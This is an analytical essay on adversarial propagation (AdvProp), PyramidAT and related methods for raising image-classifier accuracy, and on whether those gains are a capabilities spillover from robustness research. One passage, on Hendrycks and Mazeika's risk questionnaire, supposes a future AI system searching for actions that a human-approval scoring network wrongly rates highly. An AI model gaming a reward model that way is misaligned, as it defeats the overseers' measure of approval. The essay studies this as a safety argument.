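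Choosing the hardest version adds only a little accuracy. B8 scored 85.57% when fine-tuned with CutMix alone and 85.80% with MaxUp. Across seven networks, MaxUp's advantage over CutMix ranged from 0.23 to 0.46 points and averaged 0.33. Each gain is small enough to doubt by itself, but all seven networks improved.

Four forward passes and one backward pass need about twice as much computation as standard training, because a backward pass usually takes about twice as much as a forward pass. Gong and colleagues nevertheless describe the extra computation as insignificant, because only the hardest version needs a backward pass. Five-step AdvProp needs much more, at seven times the computation of standard training.

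AdvProp may also have contributed to the 85.8%. Google released two versions of B8, one trained with AdvProp and one with RandAugment, and their scores are so close that the CutMix result of 85.57% could have come from either.

### Fine-tuning AdvProp's networks

Touvron and colleagues, at Facebook, did start from AdvProp's weights. They wanted to correct a mismatch between training and testing. Training usually crops a random rectangle from each photograph and resizes it, whereas testing uses a square from the centre, so objects appear at different scales. The remedy is to retrain the last layer or the top few layers for a few epochs at the test resolution. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after this retraining, for ImageNet and for the version of ImageNetV2 that most resembles it.

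| | ImageNet, AdvProp | ImageNet, fine-tuned | ImageNetV2, AdvProp | ImageNetV2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 67.8 |
| B1 | 79.6 | 81.3 | 67.5 | 70.1 |
| B2 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 68.9 | 70.8 |
| B3 | 81.9 | 83.0 | 70.9 | 72.7 |
| B4 | 83.3 | 84.0 | 72.9 | 73.9 |
| B5 | 84.3 | 84.7 | 74.6 | 75.1 |
| B6 | 84.8 | 84.9 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| B7 | 85.2 | 85.3 | 76.1 | 75.8 |
| B8 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 76.1 | 75.9 |

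Fine-tuning adds 1.7 points to B0's accuracy, far more than AdvProp's 0.3. But the comparison favors fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned B0 takes images 320 pixels wide instead of 224 and so needs about twice as much computation per image.

The improvement nearly disappears for the largest networks. B8 gains 0.2 points on ImageNet but loses 0.2 on ImageNetV2. The loss is only 20 images and could easily be chance, but the second test set still doesn't support the 85.7% record. Touvron and colleagues write that their improvement remains on ImageNetV2. This is true at every size for the networks they fine-tuned after training with extra data, but only up to B5 for the AdvProp networks in the table.

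These results show that developers could build on AdvProp's networks. However, the paper does not fine-tune matching EfficientNets from standard training, so the results do not show how much of AdvProp's own gain remains after fine-tuning.

### A record without adversarial examples

Brock and colleagues, at DeepMind, set their record with NFNet-F6, which has about five times as many parameters as EfficientNet-B8 and needs about six times as much computation per image. Its training recipe combines Mixup, RandAugment and CutMix with heavy Dropout. The next table shows the clean accuracy of the four smallest NFNets, averaged over three seeds, as Brock and colleagues added the three augmentations one after another.

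| | F0 | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the three augmentations (%) | 81.3 | 82.2 | 82.4 | 82.7 |
| With Mixup (%) | 82.2 | 82.9 | 83.1 | 83.5 |
| With RandAugment as well (%) | 83.2 | 84.6 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| With CutMix as well (%) | 83.6 | 84.7 | 85.1 | 85.7 |
| Total gain (points) | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

All the networks trained for 360 epochs, with or without the augmentations. Together, the augmentations added three to four times as much accuracy as AdvProp had added to EfficientNet-B7, although AdvProp's baseline already included AutoAugment.

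NFNets also make better use of training time. On Google's TPUv3 processors, one training step takes 1.40 seconds for both NFNet-F5 and EfficientNet-B7, but F5 scores 86.0% and B7 84.7%. Five-step AdvProp raised B7's accuracy by 0.7 points but took seven times the usual training computation. However, F5 needs nearly eight times as many operations as B7 to classify an image.

F5's final gain, from 86.0% to 86.3%, came from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which perturbs the network's parameters instead of its input images. The comparison does not average the SAM result over several seeds. Brock and colleagues modified SAM so that it lengthened each training step by 40% instead of doubling it. The record recipe thus kept the idea of training against a worst-case change, but in a form that takes much less compute than attacking every image.

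Adversarial examples might still have improved an NFNet. Their absence from the published recipe is weak evidence against them, because researchers rarely report everything they tried and dropped, and the extra compute may have kept the NFNet researchers from trying adversarial examples at all.

### Adding adversarial examples to stronger networks

A better test is to add adversarial examples to a network that is already strong and see what share of its errors they remove. AdvProp removed about 4.6% of EfficientNet-B8's errors. The high-frequency method of Bai and colleagues removed only 1.6% of VOLO-D5's, and discrete adversarial training removed 0.9% of the errors of a ViT-Huge that started at 86.90% accuracy. These were different methods on different networks, but the two later results suggest that the benefit shrinks faster than the number of errors left to correct.

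Two other comparisons show the same pattern. Five-step PyramidAT gained only 0.26 points on ViT-S/16 under strong augmentation, and its gain on ViT-B/16 was about half as large after pre-training on ImageNet-21K. Brock and colleagues expect regularisation to become unnecessary and even harmful with a very large training set, because it stops the network from using its full capacity to learn the data. Their best network reached 89.2% after pre-training on 300 million labelled images. If adversarial examples work mainly by reducing overfitting, they should add little at that scale.

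Work from 2025 and 2026 on adversarial training has mostly tried to lose less clean accuracy, rather than to beat standard training. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, leave the most important parts of each image unperturbed. In the automatic version of their method, SIP-AT, a separate, adversarially trained network supplies the gradient for each pixel value. The method protects the smallest set of values that accounts for half of the total gradient, and the attack may change only the rest. The network being trained can then still learn from fragile details in the protected parts that an ordinary attack would destroy.

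They trained each network five times on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of small photographs in 100 classes) or CUB-200-2011, a set of about 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species. The attacks during training used ε = 8. The table gives average clean accuracy in per cent; the last column is in percentage points.

| | Standard training | Adversarial-only training | SIP-AT | SIP-AT minus standard |
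|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91.67 | 74.39 | 82.34 | −9.33 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | 93.55 | 83.85 | 86.07 | −7.48 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 70.90 | 53.98 | 58.97 | −11.93 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34 | 74.65 | 57.39 | 63.93 | −10.72 |
| CUB, ResNet-50 | 73.72 | 34.63 | 57.21 | −16.51 |
| CUB, DenseNet-121 | 76.88 | 37.44 | 63.32 | −13.56 |

The improvement in the title is only relative to other adversarial training. SIP-AT is 2 to 26 points more accurate than the usual defence, but every network is at least 7 points less accurate than after standard training. Redgrave and Czajka also state that SIP-AT has higher clean accuracy than the other adversarial methods on every dataset and architecture. This is true of the automatic version in the table, but a second version, in which people marked the birds by hand, scored below a rival method on both CUB networks.

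SIP-AT trains only on perturbed images, with a stronger attack than AdvProp's and without ImageNet, so we can't tell from it whether mixed training still helps a modern ImageNet network. We can't tell from Bunzel's 2026 comparison of robust ImageNet models either, because those models, whose clean accuracy ranges from about 50% to 84%, have to withstand attacks, and AdvProp loses robustness when it discards the auxiliary BN.

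*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) is closer in its choice of network, a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. But its "adversarial" images are photographs with added blur or noise, not perturbations computed by an attack. Fine-tuning on blurred images improved accuracy on new blurred images, most when the training blur was strongest. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs hardly changed. This matches the earlier finding that random noise did little for clean accuracy, but it does not show what gradient-based perturbations would do during fine-tuning.

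### Object detection

Researchers soon applied AdvProp to other tasks. *Fast AdvProp* lists work on object detection, contrastive learning (which trains a network without labels by comparing images), and training with extremely large batches. The detection work includes *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) by Chen and colleagues, three of whom had also written the AdvProp paper. The list shows that other groups, and some of the same people, found the idea worth pursuing, but not how often it raised accuracy.

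Fast AdvProp's detection experiment showed no gain on clean images, but it used the one-step attack on a fifth of each batch, so full AdvProp might have done better.

*IPG* (2025), a later detection study, generates adversarial patches, which are conspicuous squares that someone could print and place in a scene to mislead a detector. It trained a detector on an equal mix of clean images and images with patches. On clean images, this detector was somewhat less accurate than one trained without patches, although *IPG* concludes that the equal split was enough to maintain clean accuracy. Patches can cover part of an object completely, so this result is weak evidence about the faint perturbations that AdvProp uses. Still, it shows that keeping half of the training images clean does not guarantee a gain.

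### Why developers may leave adversarial examples out

Chiang and colleagues say that AdvProp and PyramidAT have stayed out of standard training pipelines because they take too much compute. This is their judgement rather than a survey result, but it is plausible because Mixup is much easier to add than a five-step attack. They also note that most industrial users care more about clean accuracy and distribution shift than about deliberate attacks, so there should be demand for such a method if it needed less compute.

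The move away from batch normalisation (BN) is a second obstacle. Brock and colleagues object that BN is slow, behaves differently in training and testing, and makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch. They warn that this dependence can let a network "cheat", as happened in Fast AdvProp when batch statistics leaked information about the labels. NFNets with BN took 20% to 40% longer to train than those without it, and the F4 and F5 versions did not train stably with BN.

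AdvProp's original form needs BN layers to duplicate, but a developer could duplicate some other small component in a network without BN. Most of the auxiliary BN's benefit seems to come from its separate scale and shift, and ViT-B/16 gained 0.9 points from a second classification token alone.

Augmentation that takes little compute is probably the strongest competitor to AdvProp, although it doesn't help every network either. Brock and colleagues found that RandAugment strongly improved EfficientNets, but that adding Mixup and CutMix brought no further gain. They also list B7 with RandAugment at 84.7%, 0.3 points below the figure in the RandAugment paper. With the lower figure, AdvProp's lead over RandAugment on B7 is 0.5 points instead of 0.2, so AdvProp seems harder to replace for that network.

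In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025), all five augmentations tested lowered ImageNet accuracy compared with plain training, which reached only 69.48%. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image, lowered accuracy by 0.15 points, and RandAugment lowered it by 0.63. On CIFAR-100, the same two methods raised accuracy by 5.58 and 9.38 points.

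Kurakin and colleagues' explanation, that adversarial training lowers accuracy because it regularises the model, would also fit these results. Ordinary augmentation therefore has some of the same limits as adversarial examples, but a developer can find those limits with much less compute.

Extra data improves accuracy more than any of these methods. In Touvron and colleagues' comparison, B7 scores 86.9% with Noisy Student, which adds 300 million unlabelled images to the training data. That is 1.7 points higher than B7 with AdvProp. Adversarial examples could also be added to Noisy Student, but there would be fewer errors left for them to correct.

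### Label errors and small gains

Some of the remaining errors on ImageNet are errors in its labels. A photograph may show a desk, a screen and a keyboard, while the original label names only one of them. B8 without extra data scores 85.5% with the original labels and 89.6% with the corrected labels of ImageNet-ReaL. Very roughly, about 2,000 of B8's reasonable answers count as wrong under the original labels, nearly six times the 350 images that AdvProp gained.

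A gain of 350 images can still be meaningful, because random label errors would hide only a little of it. If 5% of the labels were wrong at random, and neither network ever predicted those wrong labels, a true gain of 0.7 points would appear as 0.67.

Systematic errors are a greater problem, because a network can learn them. If the people who labelled ImageNet usually chose "desk" over "screen", a network that learns this habit from the training set will score higher without getting better at recognising objects. The next table compares B8 with EfficientNet-L2, a 480-million-parameter network trained with the Noisy Student method.

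| | Original labels (%) | Corrected labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B8, no extra data | 85.5 | 89.6 |
| EfficientNet-L2, 300 million extra images | 88.4 | 90.6 |
| Difference (points) | 2.9 | 1.0 |

Nearly two thirds of L2's lead disappears when the labels improve. Learned labelling habits could explain part of this. Touvron and colleagues suggest that overfitting to the validation images may also contribute, because Noisy Student used those images to filter its extra data.

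PyramidAT passes this check well, since its gain on ViT-B/16 was 1.79 points with the original labels and 1.68 with the corrected ones. The same check for AdvProp requires corrected-label scores for EfficientNets trained with AdvProp and for EfficientNets trained the standard way. Touvron and colleagues don't report separate scores for the standard ones. Google has released both sets of weights, so anyone could run the comparison without training a network.

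## Whether the gains count as a spillover from robustness research

A spillover is a gain in general capability that results from work on making systems robust. Some AI safety researchers judge research by whether it improves safety more than capability, so spillovers would make work on adversarial robustness less attractive to them. AdvProp and PyramidAT are possible examples of spillovers, because both use methods from research on adversarial attacks to raise accuracy on ordinary photographs.

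### Capabilities externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, point out that an attempt to improve safety can also make a system more capable, a side effect they call a capabilities externality. In their view, a method that raises a safety score and leaves general capability unchanged clearly helps. A method that raises both has a less certain effect, because a more capable system makes fewer mistakes but can do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. They ask safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability, but do not claim that capability gains are bad in themselves.

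In practice, they want researchers to measure how much a method improves a safety metric, such as accuracy under attack, and how much it changes a correlate of general capability. AdvProp's main result, higher ImageNet accuracy, is a gain on one of the two correlates they suggest for detecting an externality.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also fill in a risk questionnaire for the paper in which Mądry and colleagues set out adversarial-only training. They count it as safety research because robustness could make it harder for a future AI system to exploit a network that scores its actions for human approval. If the system chose its actions to get high scores, it would search for ones that the network wrongly rates highly, much as an attack on an image classifier searches for pixel values that cause errors.

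They conclude that adversarial-only training improves the balance, since it lowers clean accuracy and makes training more expensive. In their questionnaire answer on how the work could speed up capabilities, they mention that adversarial training has improved language models, and describe this as a one-off with little room for further gains. They do not mention AdvProp, which was then more than two years old. They also leave the capability boxes unticked, because the language-model gains came from other papers. Scoring each paper only on its own results will miss most spillovers, because they usually appear in other papers.

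### How robustness scores relate to capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2024) tested whether scores on safety benchmarks simply follow general capability. The paper uses its title term for presenting capability improvements as safety progress. For image networks, it measured capability by ImageNet accuracy and calculated rank correlations, which are 100% when two measures put the networks in the same order and −100% when the orders are opposite. Its robustness results use 63 adversarially trained networks.

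Accuracy on ImageNet-A correlated at 97.9% with ImageNet accuracy, while accuracy under a PGD attack at ε = 8 correlated at −41.8%. For comparison, the capability benchmarks for language models correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-A now measures little besides overall performance, and that resistance to gradient attacks is a separate property. The conclusion about ImageNet-A is more credible because Hendrycks and Basart helped create that test set.

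The negative correlation is across finished networks and doesn't take into account where the techniques that made them accurate came from, so it can't rule out that robustness research advances capabilities. An AdvProp network has high clean accuracy and almost no adversarial robustness, so adding several to the sample would probably make the correlation more negative, even though AdvProp is a leading candidate for a spillover.

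The sign of the correlation also depends on which networks are in the sample. In the 2026 comparison by Bunzel, the ten most robust ImageNet models have a mean clean accuracy of 77.94%, which implies a mean of about 70.7% for the other twenty. The more robust models on this leaderboard tend to be more accurate, probably because newer architectures improve both. Training one architecture against increasingly strong attacks usually makes it more robust but less accurate on clean images. A sample with many versions of the same few networks could therefore give a negative correlation, though Ren and colleagues also used a stronger perturbation than the leaderboard's ε = 4.

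### Where the techniques came from

Whether the gains count as a spillover from robustness research depends on where the techniques came from and whether the gains would likely have come anyway. What the techniques' inventors wanted and whether the finished networks are more robust matter for a separate question, which is whether the AdvProp and PyramidAT papers are themselves safety research.

Most of the main components have an earlier source in work on attacks and defences.

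| Component | Used in | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | Both | Mądry and colleagues, on resisting attacks |
| Clean and adversarial losses together | Both | Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy; Kurakin and colleagues |
| Separate batch normalisation layers | AdvProp | *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* |
| Attack aimed at a random label | PyramidAT | Kurakin and colleagues |
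| Perturbations at three scales, matched Dropout | PyramidAT | Introduced by Herrmann and colleagues |

AdvProp's link to robustness research is especially close. Cihang Xie and Alan Yuille published *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* in June 2019, five months before AdvProp, and had also co-written a defence that removes noise from a network's internal features. Zhang and colleagues point out that *Intriguing properties* keeps the BN layers for adversarial examples after training, while AdvProp keeps those for clean images.

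The June paper's 0.4-point gain for ResNet-152 may mean that the benefit to clean accuracy first appeared as a by-product of a robustness experiment. However, a later version cites AdvProp, so Xie and Yuille revised the paper after AdvProp and could have added the result then.

### What the inventors wanted

Xie and colleagues write that they are shifting their focus from defence to accuracy. Herrmann and colleagues state that neither they nor the AdvProp researchers are concerned with adversarial robustness. Neither group presents higher clean accuracy as a safety result, so the charge of safetywashing does not apply.

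AdvProp's weak attacks suit the aim of higher accuracy, but they are poor evidence of it, because the leaderboard of defended ImageNet models also uses ε = 4. PyramidAT differs more clearly from defence work because its attack targets a random label.

These aims make the two papers accuracy research, but their gains could still be a spillover from robustness research. Techniques often spill over because someone with a different goal adopts them.

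The finished AdvProp network is not robust to attacks, so any safety benefit must lie in accuracy under distribution shift.

### Distribution shift as a safety benefit

Hendrycks and Mazeika define robustness research broadly, as work that helps systems withstand adversaries, unusual situations and rare extreme events. Under this definition, a network that classifies images with snow or motion blur more accurately is safer, even if an attacker can still fool it. Herrmann and colleagues similarly argue that reliable use in the real world requires robustness to unfamiliar data. On this view, AdvProp and PyramidAT contributed something to safety as well as to accuracy.

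One objection is that more accurate networks do better on shifted images anyway. Ren and colleagues note that early research on corrupted images used measures that controlled for general capability, but that later work moved away from them. A fair test therefore compares the gain under distribution shift with the gain from achieving the same rise in clean accuracy by another method.

The published EfficientNet results allow a rough version of this test. Enlarging the network from B5 to B7 under standard training raised clean accuracy by 0.8 points. The third column shows the accompanying changes scaled down to match AdvProp's 0.7-point gain on B7.

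| | B5 to B7, standard training | Expected for a 0.7-point gain | AdvProp on B7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (points) | +0.8 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| ImageNet-A (points) | +8.3 | +7.3 | +7.0 |
| ImageNet-C (mCE) | −2.9 | −2.5 | −6.5 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (points) | +1.0 | +0.9 | +4.8 |

AdvProp's large improvement on ImageNet-A is about what a bigger network with the same clean accuracy would have achieved, as expected from the 97.9% correlation. Its improvements on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet are much larger than expected. The comparison on these two datasets somewhat favours AdvProp, because all networks were tested at 224 pixels and larger EfficientNets are trained at higher resolutions.

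For ViT-B/16, standard training followed by fine-tuning at 384 pixels gives almost the same clean accuracy as PyramidAT at 224 pixels, so their other scores can be compared directly.

| | Standard training, 384 pixels | PyramidAT, 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (%) | 81.44 | 81.71 |
| ImageNet-A (%) | 26.20 | 22.99 |
| ObjectNet (%) | 35.59 | 32.92 |
| ImageNet-C (mCE) | 58.19 | 44.99 |
| ImageNet-R (%) | 38.15 | 47.66 |
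| ImageNet-Sketch (%) | 28.13 | 36.77 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (%) | 8.36 | 19.14 |

PyramidAT does better on corrupted images, drawings and other renditions, and worse on the two sets of difficult photographs. Resolution may affect some of these scores directly, especially on ImageNet-C, but the pattern matches the EfficientNet results. If accuracy on corrupted and stylised images counts as safety, both methods seem to improve the balance between safety and capability for those images, but not for difficult photographs.

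### The size of the effect

EfficientNet-B6 with AdvProp scores 84.8%, while the larger B7 scores 84.5% with standard training. B6 needs about half as much computation to classify an image, so in this case AdvProp raises accuracy slightly more than doubling that computation does. The 0.3-point difference between two single runs could be partly due to chance, but B6 with AdvProp beat the standard B7 at all four attack strengths from ε = 1 to ε = 4.

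The comparison gives a different result for smaller networks. The table compares each network trained with AdvProp, at its best ε, with the next larger network trained with standard training.

| | B0 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 | B6 | B7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AdvProp (%) | 77.6 | 79.6 | 80.5 | 81.9 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 84.8 | 85.2 |
| Next size, standard training (%) | 79.2 | 80.3 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 83.7 | 84.2 | 84.5 | 84.8 |
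| Difference (points) | −1.6 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −1.1 | −0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.4 |

AdvProp replaces a size increase only from B5 upwards, where enlarging the network adds just 0.3 to 0.5 points.

Training with AdvProp also takes more compute. Suppose a forward pass through B7 takes one unit of compute and a backward pass takes two. Standard training of B7 then takes 3 units per photograph in each epoch. Five-step AdvProp on B6 takes 7 × 1.5 = 10.5 units, or 7.5 more. With 1.28 million photographs, the difference is 9.6 million units per epoch. B6 saves half a unit on every image it later classifies, so it must classify about 19 million images to make up for each epoch of training. For an assumed schedule of 350 epochs, the total is about 6.7 billion images.

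The one-step attack lowers this to about 1.3 billion, and B6 still scores 84.6%. A company that sorts photographs for many users could exceed either figure, but a research group probably would not.

AdvProp's effect is modest compared with overall progress on ImageNet. Bunzel gives 91.0% as the best accuracy of any network by 2022, 6.5 points above the standard B7 of 2019. AdvProp's gain of 0.7 points on B7 is about a ninth of what all new methods, larger networks and larger datasets together achieved in those three years.

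### From this case to a general argument

A critic of robustness research could argue from this case as follows.

1. Robustness research produced the techniques behind AdvProp and PyramidAT.
2. Those techniques raised ImageNet accuracy.
3. Without robustness research, the rise would have come later or not at all.
4. Higher ImageNet accuracy is an advance in general capability.
5. Other robustness research has similar effects.
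6. Therefore, robustness research advances capabilities.

Adversarial training was never used only in robustness research. Kurakin and colleagues give it two purposes, to resist attacks or to reduce errors on clean images, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had already used it to reduce errors on clean images of handwritten digits. Xie and colleagues cite two further methods that use adversarial examples to learn from partly labelled data. EfficientNet-B7 also gained accuracy with a one-step attack or with a single set of batch normalization (BN) layers, so the components most specific to defence were not essential for that model. The critic can reply that the ResNets needed separate BN layers, which came directly from a robustness paper. The premise that the gains are a spillover from robustness research is therefore sound for the ResNets but only partly true for B7.

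AdvProp and PyramidAT used more computation than their baselines, but the runs with random noise and with a single set of batch normalization layers suggest that the extra computation alone does not explain the gains. It is less certain how much the adversarial examples add, since PyramidAT's gain shrank on a smaller transformer with a stronger training recipe.

Accuracy researchers had other ways to reach the same scores. RandAugment came close to AdvProp on EfficientNet-B7, and NFNets passed AdvProp's record 15 months later with a training recipe that doesn't list adversarial examples. Robustness research therefore brought a given ImageNet accuracy forward by about 15 months at most, and perhaps by much less.

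Someone might also have developed the method purely to improve accuracy, which was an aim from the start. Robustness research could even have delayed it, because by 2019 repeated drops in ImageNet accuracy had convinced many researchers that adversarial training harms clean accuracy, so they had little reason to try weak attacks on large networks. The critic's best reply is that AdvProp came from people who already worked on defences and had the code and experience to train against attacks on ImageNet. Robustness research was therefore the most likely route to the discovery, though not the only one.

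**ImageNet accuracy as capability.** Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend ImageNet accuracy as a correlate of general capability, and Ren and colleagues use it as their only measure of capability for image networks, so safety researchers who accept these methods should count the gain as a gain in capability. But the gain is narrow, a few hundred more correct labels on a fixed set of photographs, and ImageNet accuracy can rise without general capability rising. Ren and colleagues measure the capability of language models with 12 benchmarks, which cover mathematics, reasoning and other skills, and the AdvProp and PyramidAT results are not evidence about any of those.

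Together, the first four premises support the limited conclusion that robustness research contributed to a small gain in image recognition and probably made it happen sooner. The general conclusion also needs evidence that this case is typical.

### What one case can show about a field

One case is enough to refute the claim that robustness research never improves capability, but it doesn't show how often this happens. AdvProp and PyramidAT attract attention because they succeeded, and nobody writes a history of the defence papers that led to no gain in accuracy. The average contribution per paper would be substantial if ten robustness papers had produced these two methods and tiny if a thousand had, and we can't tell which from the methods alone.

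Hendrycks and Mazeika mention similar gains in language models, and Herrmann and colleagues cite better machine translation, so "one-off" seems too dismissive. But all these gains come from adversarial training, which is only one part of robustness research. Bunzel also lists defences that clean up an image before the network classifies it, and detectors that flag suspicious inputs. Neither has an obvious use in raising accuracy on ordinary photographs.

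Robustness research directly produces defended models, and 29 of the 30 defended ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison are no more accurate than their standard counterparts. This does not cancel the spillover, because a developer who wants accuracy can ignore the defended models and still use AdvProp.

The effect of one more project may also differ from the average for the field. Hendrycks and Mazeika give adversarial robustness their highest grade for importance and their lowest for neglectedness, meaning that many people already work on it. In a crowded field, someone else would probably have made any given discovery soon afterwards, so one more project should add little to either capabilities or safety.

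A better estimate would start with a sample of robustness papers chosen without regard to their later influence. Researchers could then trace which accuracy methods drew on the sampled papers, and compare their gains with those from ordinary accuracy research of similar cost.
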